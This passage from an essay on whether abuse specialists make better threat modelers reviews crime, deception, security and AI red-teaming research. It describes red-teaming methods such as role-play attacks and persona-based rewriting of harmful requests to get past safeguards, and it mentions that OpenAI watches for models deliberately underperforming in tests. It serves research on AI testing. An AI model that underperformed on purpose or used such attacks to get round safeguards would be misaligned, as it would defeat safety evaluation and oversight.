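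Some of the other differences are also less certain than the table suggests. In distance walked and number of items, the burglars differed reliably only from the nonoffenders, not from the other prisoners. For entry at the rear, the paper gives a p-value (the probability of differences at least this large if the groups were really alike) of 0.04, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.07. The researchers also classified people as experienced burglars partly by how knowledgeably they talked during the virtual burglary, which could exaggerate that group's skill.

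The preference for end houses is the clearest result, and it fits what burglars have told interviewers for decades. They describe "half-looking" at houses on their way home without planning a burglary, a habit they never quite lose. Psychologists explain this as ordinary expertise. With practice, people notice relevant details without trying, remember them as familiar patterns, and act on them with little deliberation. Meenaghan and colleagues (2023) point out in a follow-up study that it is less clear how much practice this takes.

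### Police officers and lies

Police officers get practice at judging whether people are lying, but practice does not always sharpen judgment in this way. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Participants typically watched, heard or read a short statement and called it true or false. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Participants were right 54 percent of the time on average, recognizing 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

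In 19 of the studies, lay people judged the same statements as professionals whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. On average, the lay people were more accurate by 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.105 in their favor to 0.055 in favor of the professionals. Any advantage for the professionals is probably too small to matter. A 2006 meta-analysis by Aamodt and Custer also found no relationship between years of experience and accuracy.

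Experience may make people more suspicious. Across all the studies, professionals believed 52 percent of statements and lay people 56 percent, but the gap was smaller and not statistically significant when both groups judged the same statements. An investigator who becomes more suspicious without becoming more accurate will catch a few more liars but also accuse more honest people.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible reasons for such poor results. People might rely on the wrong signs, or there might be few right ones to find. Research on 158 possible signs of lying favors the second explanation. Most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally only weakly related to it, so detectives have few reliable signs to learn from experience.

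Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarizes a meta-analysis of adults judging children's statements. Professionals outperformed lay people, and more confident adults were more often right, but as a group the adults did no better than chance at recognizing false statements.

These experiments leave out much of what investigators do. The judges had a brief statement from a stranger and could not check it, whereas a fraud investigator can compare a customer's story with the bank records. The research is no reason to doubt someone who has traced a payment, but it is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to recognize a scammer by the tone of a chat, especially since people who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard the speaker.

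### When to trust experience

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions even though they had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuition often works.

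Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. Long-range political forecasters do not meet the conditions, and Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's roughly 15-year study, which found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

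Confidence is a poor guide to which kind of expert someone is. It depends largely on whether the evidence seems consistent, and weak evidence can seem consistent if it repeats the same point. Kahneman saw this in himself as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate he interviewed.

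The feedback a detective gets can be worse than none. When he disbelieves a suspect, presses him for hours and gets a confession, he takes this as proof that his hunch was right. The liars he believes go home, and he may never find out that they lied. After twenty years he can remember dozens of liars he caught and hardly any who fooled him, so he has good reason to feel skilled whether or not he is.

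In some settings, feedback misleads. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them.

Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". In their example, auditors who are good at judging hard figures, such as unpaid customer bills, may be much worse at judging softer evidence, such as signs of fraud. Their source is a personal communication from another psychologist rather than a published experiment, but the example is a useful warning against treating "fraud expertise" as one skill.

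Skill can also be hard to put into words. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which were new to the medical literature. An investigator may likewise have more to say about the last six accounts she closed than about how people might abuse a new product.

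### Chargebacks and influence campaigns

Payment fraud meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than most other kinds of abuse do. Stolen cards leave recurring patterns, and most losses eventually show up as chargebacks, although the delay misled PayPal's founders. Some chargebacks are also misleading, because customers occasionally dispute purchases they really made.

A less obvious gap in the feedback is that reviewers often don't find out when they have blocked an honest customer. Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 suspicious orders, approves 900 and blocks 100. Three months later, 18 of the approved orders have become chargebacks, and she can study what she missed. But she hears from the 100 blocked customers only if they complain. If 60 of them were honest and ten complain, she will think 90 percent of her blocks were right, when only 40 percent were. The company could close the gap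 by approving a small random sample of the orders she wanted to block, though this would let some extra fraud through.

Where losses are recorded regularly, a statistical model can learn from them too. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgments with those of formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals in eight, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein think formulas should replace loan officers' judgment of who will default.

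A machine-learning researcher with good data may well, therefore, score transactions better than an investigator who relies on good instincts. But a formula needs fairly stable conditions and many similar cases. Before a launch, the investigator's experience is more useful, provided that fraud on the new product resembles fraud on the old ones.

Analysts get much poorer feedback on covert influence campaigns, in which people hide who they are to sway opinion. An analyst who suspects that forty accounts are linked can often confirm it, and may become very good at this. But the analyst can't easily tell whether the posts changed anyone's mind, because counts of likes and shares don't show what readers would have believed otherwise. Analysts also learn nothing from campaigns that nobody discovers.

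The same person may therefore be an excellent judge of how a campaign will get its accounts but a poor judge of whether a chatbot will make the campaign more persuasive. Recording both opinions as "expert input" in a threat model hides this difference, so it would be better to note beside each prediction how the expert could have found out that a similar prediction was wrong.

### Security experts and students

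Software engineers have tested expertise in listing the ways somebody might attack a system, a task much closer to AI threat modeling. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019) compared three security experts with computer science graduate students who had little experience of the method.

In one exercise, participants drew diagrams of cheating in an exam that students take on their own laptops, with the cheating in the middle, the threats that could lead to it on one side and the consequences on the other. In the other, they added attacks to a diagram of an online shop selling digital goods. Meland and colleagues then merged each group's answers.

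| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| **Exam:** people | 3 | about 30 |
| Different threats found | 12 | 14 |
| Found by this group only | 5 | 7 |
| Average per diagram | 6 | 3.8 |
| **Online shop:** people | 3 | about 62 |
| Different attacks found | 18 | 48 |
| Found by this group only | 1 | about 31 |

The counts of what each group missed are approximate, because one group sometimes listed separately what the other had combined. The only attack on the shop that the students missed was harvesting customers' usernames by abusing the sign-up page.

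The students succeeded partly because there were many of them. Suppose a pair of students has only a 10 percent chance of thinking of a particular attack. At least one of 31 pairs will then think of it 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³¹). An expert might be four times as likely as a pair to think of it, but at least one of three such experts would do so only 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). A company that can afford either three experts or thirty beginners might reasonably choose the beginners if it only wants a long list of attacks.

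Individual experts listed more threats to the exam than the students did, but each expert worked alone for about an hour, while the students worked in groups of two or three for about half an hour. One expert also forgot to add any countermeasures, which left more time for listing threats. Even with that omission, the experts averaged two countermeasures per diagram for use after cheating had occurred, compared with 0.5 for the students. This resembles the attention to a crime's aftermath that Cornish's scripts are meant to encourage.

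The students also knew more than the experts about digital exams, because they had taken them and the experts had little experience of them. Meland and colleagues say they do not know how experienced the students were at cheating. The students' most common threat was a hidden crib sheet, which does not involve the laptop.

None of these counts shows which group was right, because there was no list of real attacks to compare them with. Some evidence suggests that experts make fewer mistakes. *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which 70 to 80 percent of the threats that novices listed were correct, while experts were almost always correct. Labunets and colleagues also tested 18 master's students and 15 air traffic professionals to see whether catalogs of known threats could make up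 for missing expertise. The researchers expected the students to use a catalog to find threats, and the professionals to use it to check for threats they had missed. The results partly supported the prediction about students but not the one about professionals.

The method affects the count as well. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one industrial team used STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, and another used a variant intended to produce a shorter list. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and the other team 13, but 15 of the STRIDE team's entries were too vague to assess, which left 12 correct threats against 13. The raw count therefore overstated how much more the STRIDE team had found. With one team per method, the difference in the length of the lists could also be due to the people.

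People without technical training can at least take part in such exercises. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) gave 102 people tasks using diagrams of attacks and possible defenses, and found that a very limited computing background was enough to use the diagrams. The experiment did not test whether people would think of different attacks, which is what a company hiring fraud investigators would want to know.

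### Offenders, investigators and victims

People who have been close to crime differ in what they know about it. Nee and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which Logie, Wright and Decker showed people photographs of houses and tested their memory for details that matter to a burglar. The burglars did best, followed by other offenders, then police officers, then students. The officers had presumably learned something from their work, since they did better than the students, but they remembered less than offenders who had never burgled a house.

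Remembering photographs is a different skill from predicting what offenders will do, and a specialist burglary detective might have done better than an ordinary officer. The ranking still makes sense, because a burglar compares many houses before choosing one, while the police mostly see the house he chose. Similarly, a fraud investigator sees the accounts that fraudsters opened but rarely the ones they considered and rejected. Former offenders might know more about those choices, which is one reason to listen to people who have worked in scam operations.

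Investigators have other advantages. An offender knows his own methods and perhaps those of a few associates, but an investigator may have seen hundreds of cases involving offenders who never met. She also knows which records exposed those offenders, while an offender may never learn why his account was closed and can only guess what to change.

The evidence on victims is thinner. In one study that Nee and colleagues cite, burglars recognized signs of wealth, access and security better than householders did, but householders are only potential victims, and many have never been burgled. Burglars also tend to give security devices little weight because they expect somebody to have left a weak spot. None of these experiments tested what victims learn from the crime. The joiner who paid the false invoice could probably say which sentence reassured him and why he did not phone the supplier, but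 he might not know how the offender found him.

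## Reviews of what published threat models leave out

A researcher asked the students and security experts to list ways to cheat in an exam, whereas published threat models show what technical people look for when they set the task themselves. If a whole body of work omits a common form of abuse, the researchers may never have thought of it, or they may have considered it outside their subject.

### Forty papers on smart homes

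In *Safe at Home*, Slupska (2019) reviewed 40 papers on the security of smart homes, meaning homes with internet-connected devices such as locks, cameras and speakers. She found that almost none of the researchers had considered that an abusive partner might use the devices against someone in the house.

In her doctoral thesis, *Safer (Cyber)Spaces*, Slupska (2022) explains that she chose the papers by searching the academic database Scopus for "security analysis" together with "smart" and "home". The search returned 82 documents. She removed 33 that nobody had cited, because she wanted influential work, then seven unrelated to smart homes and two that did not analyze security.

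Only 16 of the 40 papers named any kind of attacker, and Slupska counted 29 mentions in total. The most common was a remote attacker who came in over the network, with seven mentions, followed by an "external adversary" with six. Burglars came up twice and an arsonist once. Seven papers mentioned an "internal adversary" or a "privileged insider", but they all meant an employee of the company that sold or operated the device, rather than someone in the home, such as a husband. One "malicious user" was a customer who might steal the manufacturer's secrets.

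The exception was an analysis of the August smart lock by Fuller and colleagues (2017). Residents open the lock by phone, and anyone with an "owner" account can see who has come and gone, add people, and remove anyone, including other owners. In their scenario, Alice makes Bob an owner and later cancels his access while she is out. Bob has put his phone in airplane mode with only Bluetooth on. The lock has no internet connection of its own, so the change does not reach it, and Bob can keep letting himself in until Alice's phone is back within range. A software bug also appeared to keep his visits out of the log.

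Fuller and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter in practice. They reasoned that Bob could have removed Alice first, so she should never make an owner of anyone "she does not trust immensely". Slupska replies that one resident's power to immediately shut another out is itself a threat, and that people often trust a partner immensely until the relationship ends.

It is unclear whether Fuller and colleagues had a couple in mind. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, say the Fuller paper explicitly addresses partner violence, but according to the thesis, none of the 40 did. Either way, the case reveals more than the other 39 because the researchers recorded their reasoning. They had thought of the event and seem to have lacked only a sense of how often such things happen, which someone who had worked in a women's refuge could quickly have given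 them.

The count is weaker evidence about what the researchers knew. In a "security analysis", people take a device apart to look for flaws, and an abusive partner usually doesn't need one. Researchers who study domestic abuse would probably have published elsewhere and used other words. And 24 of the papers named no attacker at all, so they did not leave out partners in particular. The review shows that an engineer who relied on this literature in 2019 would have found almost nothing about partner abuse, but it can't show how many of the researchers would have thought of it if asked.

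### An attacker who knows the password

Most smart-home systems treat anyone with the right password as entitled to use the device. This works reasonably well against a stranger, who has to guess the password, steal it or find a flaw in the software. It fails against an abusive partner, who may have bought the device, set up the account and chosen the password. In *Threat modeling for intimate partner abuse*, the security researcher Eva Galperin adds that abusers are much more persistent than most other attackers.

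Suppose a man moves out but keeps the account that controls the heating. At three in the morning he turns the thermostat up to 30°C, and an hour later he turns it off. In the manufacturer's records, this looks like a customer adjusting his heating. His wife changes the password on her own account, but he can still control the heating because his account is the main one.

Slupska and Tanczer call such a person a "UI-bound adversary", a term from Freed and colleagues for an attacker who uses only the buttons and menus that everyone else uses. Fixing every known software flaw would not stop him. As with the rental scam, removing the features he abuses may not help either, because the same camera that lets an abuser spy on his partner can let her check who is at the door.

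Security researchers already knew about attackers who hold valid passwords. They call this the insider threat and have written a great deal about disgruntled employees. Slupska and Tanczer point out that researchers almost always applied the idea to companies and hardly ever to families. Extending it to the home would have taken only a different example, and abuse specialists could presumably supply many.

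### What the checklists cover

Engineers have checklists to help them remember threats. The oldest in common use has three headings: confidentiality (only the right people can see information), integrity (nobody alters it without permission), and availability (the system works when its users need it).

STRIDE, which Microsoft produced in 1999, sorts threats into six categories. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. Tampering is altering data or equipment. Repudiation is doing something and being able to deny it. Information disclosure is letting information reach the wrong people. Denial of service is stopping legitimate users from using the system. Escalation of privilege is gaining powers the system was not supposed to give you.

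Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, compared both checklists with the ways people abuse their partners through technology. The examples below come from their analysis of a smart speaker.

| What the abuser does | Match in the three-part list | Match in STRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to the room through the speaker | Confidentiality | Information disclosure |
| Gives commands through the partner's account | None | Spoofing, escalation of privilege |
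| Restricts the partner to a child's account | Availability | Denial of service |
| Deletes appointments so that the partner doubts their own memory | Integrity | Tampering |
| Has the speaker read out abusive messages, or sets alarms for the middle of the night | None | None |

Even when a threat fits a STRIDE category, the category may not lead the engineer to a remedy. Deleting an appointment is a kind of tampering, and the usual defense is to check that whoever deletes it has permission, but the abuser already has it. STRIDE has a category for a guest who makes himself an owner, but no obvious one for an owner who misuses the powers the manufacturer gave him. Slupska and Tanczer identified five threats for a smart lock. Turk and colleagues think STRIDE covers two of them, breaking into accounts and exposing information, but misses harmful messages, abuse of ownership, and gaslighting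 (manipulating people into doubting their own memory or sanity).

Turk and colleagues propose their own checklist, HARMS, which stands for harassment, access, restrictions, manipulation and surveillance. Each heading comes with questions for the designer, such as "Can one user restrict another user's capabilities?" When they applied both checklists to the speaker, they found the midnight alarms and the child accounts only with HARMS, while only STRIDE led them to an attacker who disconnects the mute button and one who gives the speaker commands by laser from outside the house.

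Turk and colleagues say that gaslighting fits badly into the older checklists, but in their own STRIDE analysis they listed it under repudiation, since an abuser can hide what he has done from the rest of the household. They were already thinking about abusers by then. Much of what a controlling husband does can fit under STRIDE's six headings, but an analyst who has a hacker in mind can fill in all six without ever considering such a husband.

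That suggests the checklist matters less than whom the analyst pictures when using it. But the same three researchers, who study this kind of abuse, carried out both analyses, so we do not know whether HARMS would help an engineer who knows nothing about such abuse. Giving the two lists to two groups of engineers would be an easy test.

### Asking the people at risk

Adam Shostack wrote the four questions that the industry commonly uses to begin threat modeling: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. He has since acknowledged that the "we" in his original wording ignored differences in power. The people who build the system usually answer the questions, and the people it might harm may have had no say in it.

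Slupska gives the example of the "evil maid" attack, which security researchers have studied for years. In the attack, a businessman leaves his laptop in a hotel room, and a maid tampers with it to steal his password. Such attacks do happen, but a maid is far more likely to be harassed at work than to hack a guest's computer, and hardly anyone had written a threat model for her.

For *Participatory Threat Modelling* (2021), Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues therefore held eight workshops where they asked about 90 members of the public to define the threats themselves. Participants mentioned stolen passwords and bank fraud, but many worried more about their reputations and relationships. One participant could not change their legal name in the country where they lived, so every bank transfer risked revealing that they were transgender. Most participants were well educated and somewhat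 confident with technology, which is a serious weakness in a project meant to reach people the field had ignored.

The next project addressed this by working with a single group. In *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You*, Slupska, Cho and colleagues (2022) ran five workshops with 32 migrant domestic workers in Britain, together with the support organization Voice of Domestic Workers. They asked what the workers wanted to protect, who might be watching them, and whether they had ever worked in a house with a camera. The researchers then sorted the answers into three groups and asked the workers to rank them.

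The workers ranked government surveillance first, online scams and harassment second, and monitoring by employers third. The researchers had expected employers to come first because the workers dealt with them every day. Twenty participants had worked in a home with a camera or something similar. Many disliked it, but seven said a camera could protect them against false accusations.

Some of the threats they described would be very hard to guess from the technology. One woman hesitated to take a COVID test because she lived with undocumented people and feared that officials would come to the house. Another participant described men who responded to rejection by threatening to send the police. Employers could avoid paying the minimum wage by claiming that a domestic worker was a member of the family, so a photograph of her on holiday with them could lose her a court case. An engineer looking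 for threats in a photo-sharing app might think of stalkers and identity thieves, but probably not of an employer using a holiday photograph in court.

The workers also explained how one threat made another worse. A worker with insecure immigration status is a good target for a scammer because she is unlikely to report the crime. Neither a list of separate threats nor a test of any single device would show this.

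Immigration may have ranked higher than it otherwise would have because Voice of Domestic Workers campaigns for changes to visa rules, and one of its members recruited participants and helped lead the discussions. All the participants had secure immigration status, and undocumented workers might have answered differently. No group of engineers did the same exercise, so we don't know how many of these threats they would have found. The workshops are also evidence about people at risk of abuse rather than abuse specialists, although staff at a support organization presumably hear about abuse often enough to learn its patterns.

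Researchers have since applied the same approach to AI products. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain about AI-driven home devices. The paper's threat model includes data left in device logs and data that moves between households, since the workers use smart devices in their own homes and encounter them in their employers'.

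### Seventy-six papers on red teaming

Nobody has repeated Slupska's review for AI by counting which offenders the published threat models include. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent, a study of how red teamers decide what counts as harm. It covers 76 papers in which researchers red-teamed text-based AI models or agents, selected from 433 found by searching the main conferences on language processing, machine learning and human-computer interaction.

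Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 used one from earlier work, and 18 left the decision to the model doing the judging. Fifty-three papers reused an existing list of harms, taken from sources such as older datasets, automated safety filters and AI companies' usage policies, and only four proposed a new one.

Having many researchers is less useful when they borrow from the same few lists. They lose much of the advantage that the students who listed attacks on an online shop had from working in separate groups. If the original list left out invoice fraud, dozens of later papers may omit it too, however clever their attacks are.

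Wan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of judge matters. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset the 76 papers reused most, and tried two kinds of attack on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Eight automated judges assessed the same responses. For one of the attacks, a researcher also labeled all 1,040 responses by hand.

| Judge | Attack success rate, Llama 2 | Attack success rate, Llama 3 |
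|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human rater found little difference between the models, but the HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look less safe and OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look less safe. Once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they made, the first gap could be due to chance. The second was largely an error by the moderation tool, which sees the response but not the request. It flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

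The eight judges saw only the request and the response, not the account history that could expose the invoice fraud. They would probably never see the note about the supplier's new bank anyway, because people compiling a dataset of harmful requests have no reason to include a polite business letter.

Human judges also have gaps in their knowledge. Wan and colleagues found that a person who can program can tell whether malicious code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. They recommend that researchers report what their human judges know. A fraud investigator might be as useful for judging attacks as for inventing them, since she could say whether a fake invoice would get past an accounts department.

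The researchers may have had practical reasons for using an established list of harms, so the review does not show that they were unable to think of others. An established list makes it possible to compare results, and researchers can demonstrate a new way around a model's refusals without identifying a new kind of harm. Wan and colleagues also restricted their search to papers that describe their work as red teaming, and left out studies of image models and insecure code. Their sample may miss companies' own reports, where the work of abuse specialists would be most likely to appear.

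### What OpenAI's safety frameworks track

Several AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for in their most capable models and what they will do if they find any. These documents matter more than research papers because they can affect whether a company releases a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that create "new risks of severe harm". Since April 2025 it has tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers that do not yet meet these criteria, including nuclear risks and models that deliberately underperform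 in tests.

The rental scam is plausible and a company could roughly measure it, but it would fail this test because each loss is modest and the crime is older than computers. Partner abuse can end in murder, but it would presumably fail because it isn't new either. Much of what abuse specialists know therefore falls outside the framework by design, so we can't infer from its absence whether OpenAI's staff had thought of it.

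Persuasion is a clearer case, because OpenAI used to track it and stopped. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category by the time of the April 2025 revision. Under the old rules, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, so if its next model had been somewhat more persuasive, it could have had to withhold it.

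In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle the risks of persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This is the usual reply to complaints that such frameworks are too narrow, and it is reasonable if the policies and monitoring are good. Investigators' findings from monitoring accounts are therefore important evidence in their own right.

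*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models began to approach them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even on the second list. He had liked OpenAI's original version partly because it included persuasion, which similar frameworks at other companies had never done.

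A safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the change by arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Analysts of influence campaigns have much the same difficulty after release. Monitoring gives a company real cases to study, but only after people have been exposed to the campaign.

Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which brought manipulation back under the heading "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) explained that the new document shows how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The company was still using the Preparedness Framework that August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming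 Astra model.

OpenAI probably brought persuasion back in 2026 because of the legal requirements, not because its employees had forgotten about it in 2025. A framework lists what a company has decided to measure or has to report, so it is a poor guide to which risks employees have thought of. But what a company decides to measure still affects when abuse specialists become involved. If it tests for biological weapons before release but relies on monitoring for fraud, its fraud investigators may not see a new model until people are already using it to commit fraud.

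## Experiments that compare different red teamers

Red teaming usually happens before release, when an abuse specialist could still change the product. A few experiments have recorded or varied who did the testing, but none included fraud investigators. The closest substitutes are members of stereotyped groups, clinicians, and language models playing experts.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In an early exercise, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make its chatbots "behave badly". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attacks, and that roughly 50 people made about 80 percent of them. Anthropic did not know what expertise the workers had. Some asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers could not be sure that these workers knew enough about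 weapons or chemistry to judge the answers.

Nobody in the data asked for malicious code, although the models were trained partly on Python programs. Ganguli and colleagues thought that a red team with more domain experts might have tried it. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that one model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. The role-play attack was a new way to get a bad answer rather than a new kind of harm, as one might expect from people who work with models all day.

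Anthropic interviewed trust-and-safety professionals for the project, but mainly about how to protect the crowdworkers from distress. The paper lists "Who should red team and why?" among its open questions.

### Matching testers to the people at risk

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google recruited 313 people in the United States, including members of groups that a model might insult, and collected 8,360 of their conversations with a chatbot. Each tester received instructions on which rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of that group were to carry out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half.

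Other participants then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Some of these annotators belonged to the targeted group and some did not, so the study compares people of different backgrounds both as attackers and as annotators.

| | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers:** chatbot broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| **Attackers:** chatbot broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
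| **Annotators:** saw hate speech | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| **Annotators:** saw a stereotype | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Background made a clear difference only to judgments of hate speech. (The paper also reports a combined figure for the two kinds of judgment, but for outsiders its text gives 30 percent and its table 39 percent, so the separate figures are safer to use.) Members of the targeted group more often objected when the chatbot referred to the group indirectly or used a flattering stereotype. Outsiders were more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the chatbot didn't challenge it.

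The results for attackers don't rule out an effect of background. A six-point difference (p = 0.10) is compatible with members doing anywhere from about one point worse than outsiders to about 13 points better. On the assigned rule, though, any advantage for members was probably no more than about three points.

The annotators' results give some experimental support to using fraud investigators as judges. But STAR's instructions told every tester which harm to look for, so abuse specialists had little chance to show what they should be best at, which is thinking of other harms to test. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

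STAR also compares the topics of its conversations with those of two other red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's, and with conversations that real users had flagged as bad. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the flagged conversations, but only about 1 percent of STAR's and half a percent of Anthropic's. Red teamers evidently spend little time on what most annoys ordinary users. We can't conclude that they also overlook what criminals do, because a fraudster who gets a convincing invoice from a chatbot has no reason to flag the conversation.

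Other researchers have built red teams entirely from people with firsthand knowledge. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from the leading universities in Seoul. Participants used their experiences of discrimination to devise strategies for exposing the same bias in chatbots, though some found the work stressful. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, asked 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders to test ChatGPT-5. The leaders raised harms to whole communities as well as to individual users.

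These projects show that people can turn their own experience into tests of a model. But a team of only faith leaders cannot show what a team of engineers would have missed, and both groups knew what their projects were about before they began.

Public exercises could compare red teamers from different professions, since they attract people from many. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an American exercise with 457 participants. The organizers invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers, among others, but the paper does not break the results down by profession. Fraud investigators would also have no obvious advantage at the tasks, which were to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, nonsense from a travel adviser and plot spoilers from a film guide.

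### Clinicians and engineers

Medicine is a better test of specialist knowledge, because a dangerous answer can look sensible to a layperson. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at a conference in August 2024. 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background, spent about two hours looking for realistic medical questions that chatbots answer badly. The organizers formed 12 groups of three to five people, each with at least one clinician.

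A clinician in each group described their daily work, and the group thought of ways a chatbot might help with it. The group then tried these ideas on GPT-4o, Gemini and two other models. The organizers asked participants to imagine a well-meaning doctor or nurse, so the exercise was about accidents rather than abuse.

The groups reported 32 problem prompts. In one, GPT-4o played a joint-replacement surgeon advising a 79-year-old woman with knee pain. It suggested a knee replacement as the most effective option, although the pain shot down the back of her leg, a possible sign of sciatica. In another, a participant asked about "metamorphosia", a misspelling of the medical term for a kind of distorted vision, and Llama explained how caterpillars turn into butterflies. In a third, a participant uploaded the same X-ray twice, labeled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o reported that the spine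 was now much straighter.

A typical engineer probably would not have noticed what was wrong with the advice about the knee. But the X-ray trick needs no medical training, and an engineer who distrusts image recognition might have thought of it first.

Two to four months later, the organizers tried the prompts again on every model.

| Model | Problems found on this model that recurred | Problems found on other models that also appeared here |
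|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 8 of 9 | 16 of 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 5 | 11 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 17 | 4 of 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |

Overall, 27 of 37 problems recurred on the model where the groups had found them. The other ten may have been real, since companies update their models and a chatbot's answer to the same question can change from day to day. But anyone comparing two teams would need to repeat each prompt several times, because otherwise a team could win by luck if it got a few unusual answers.

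According to the paper's abstract, working with clinicians makes it possible to identify problems that developers without clinical expertise may not recognize. That is plausible, but the workshop could not prove it, because every group had a clinician. The 12 groups found an average of 2.7 problems each, but without knowing how many problems 12 groups of engineers would have found in the same two hours, we can't tell how much the clinicians added to the count. An earlier medical workshop that Balazadeh and colleagues cite found 143 problem prompts, but it also combined clinical and technical participants.

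Adding groups of engineers would not have been enough, because they might have reported harmless answers as dangerous or found nothing wrong with the advice about the knee. Clinicians would have needed to review everything, including a sample of the answers the engineers had accepted, without knowing which group had submitted each prompt.

### Simulated experts

A company could save a lot of money if a language model could stand in for the specialist. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Persona Teaming*. They started with RainbowPlus, a program that takes harmful requests from an existing dataset and repeatedly rewrites them in different styles to get past a model's safeguards. They added a persona, a short description of a character's job, background and habits, and had the program rewrite each request as that character would.

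Two of the personas were supposed experts, a political strategist and a historical revisionist. Two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other versions, the program invented new experts or new users to suit each request. Each version produced about 2,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
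|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Invented experts | 0.23 | 0.62 |
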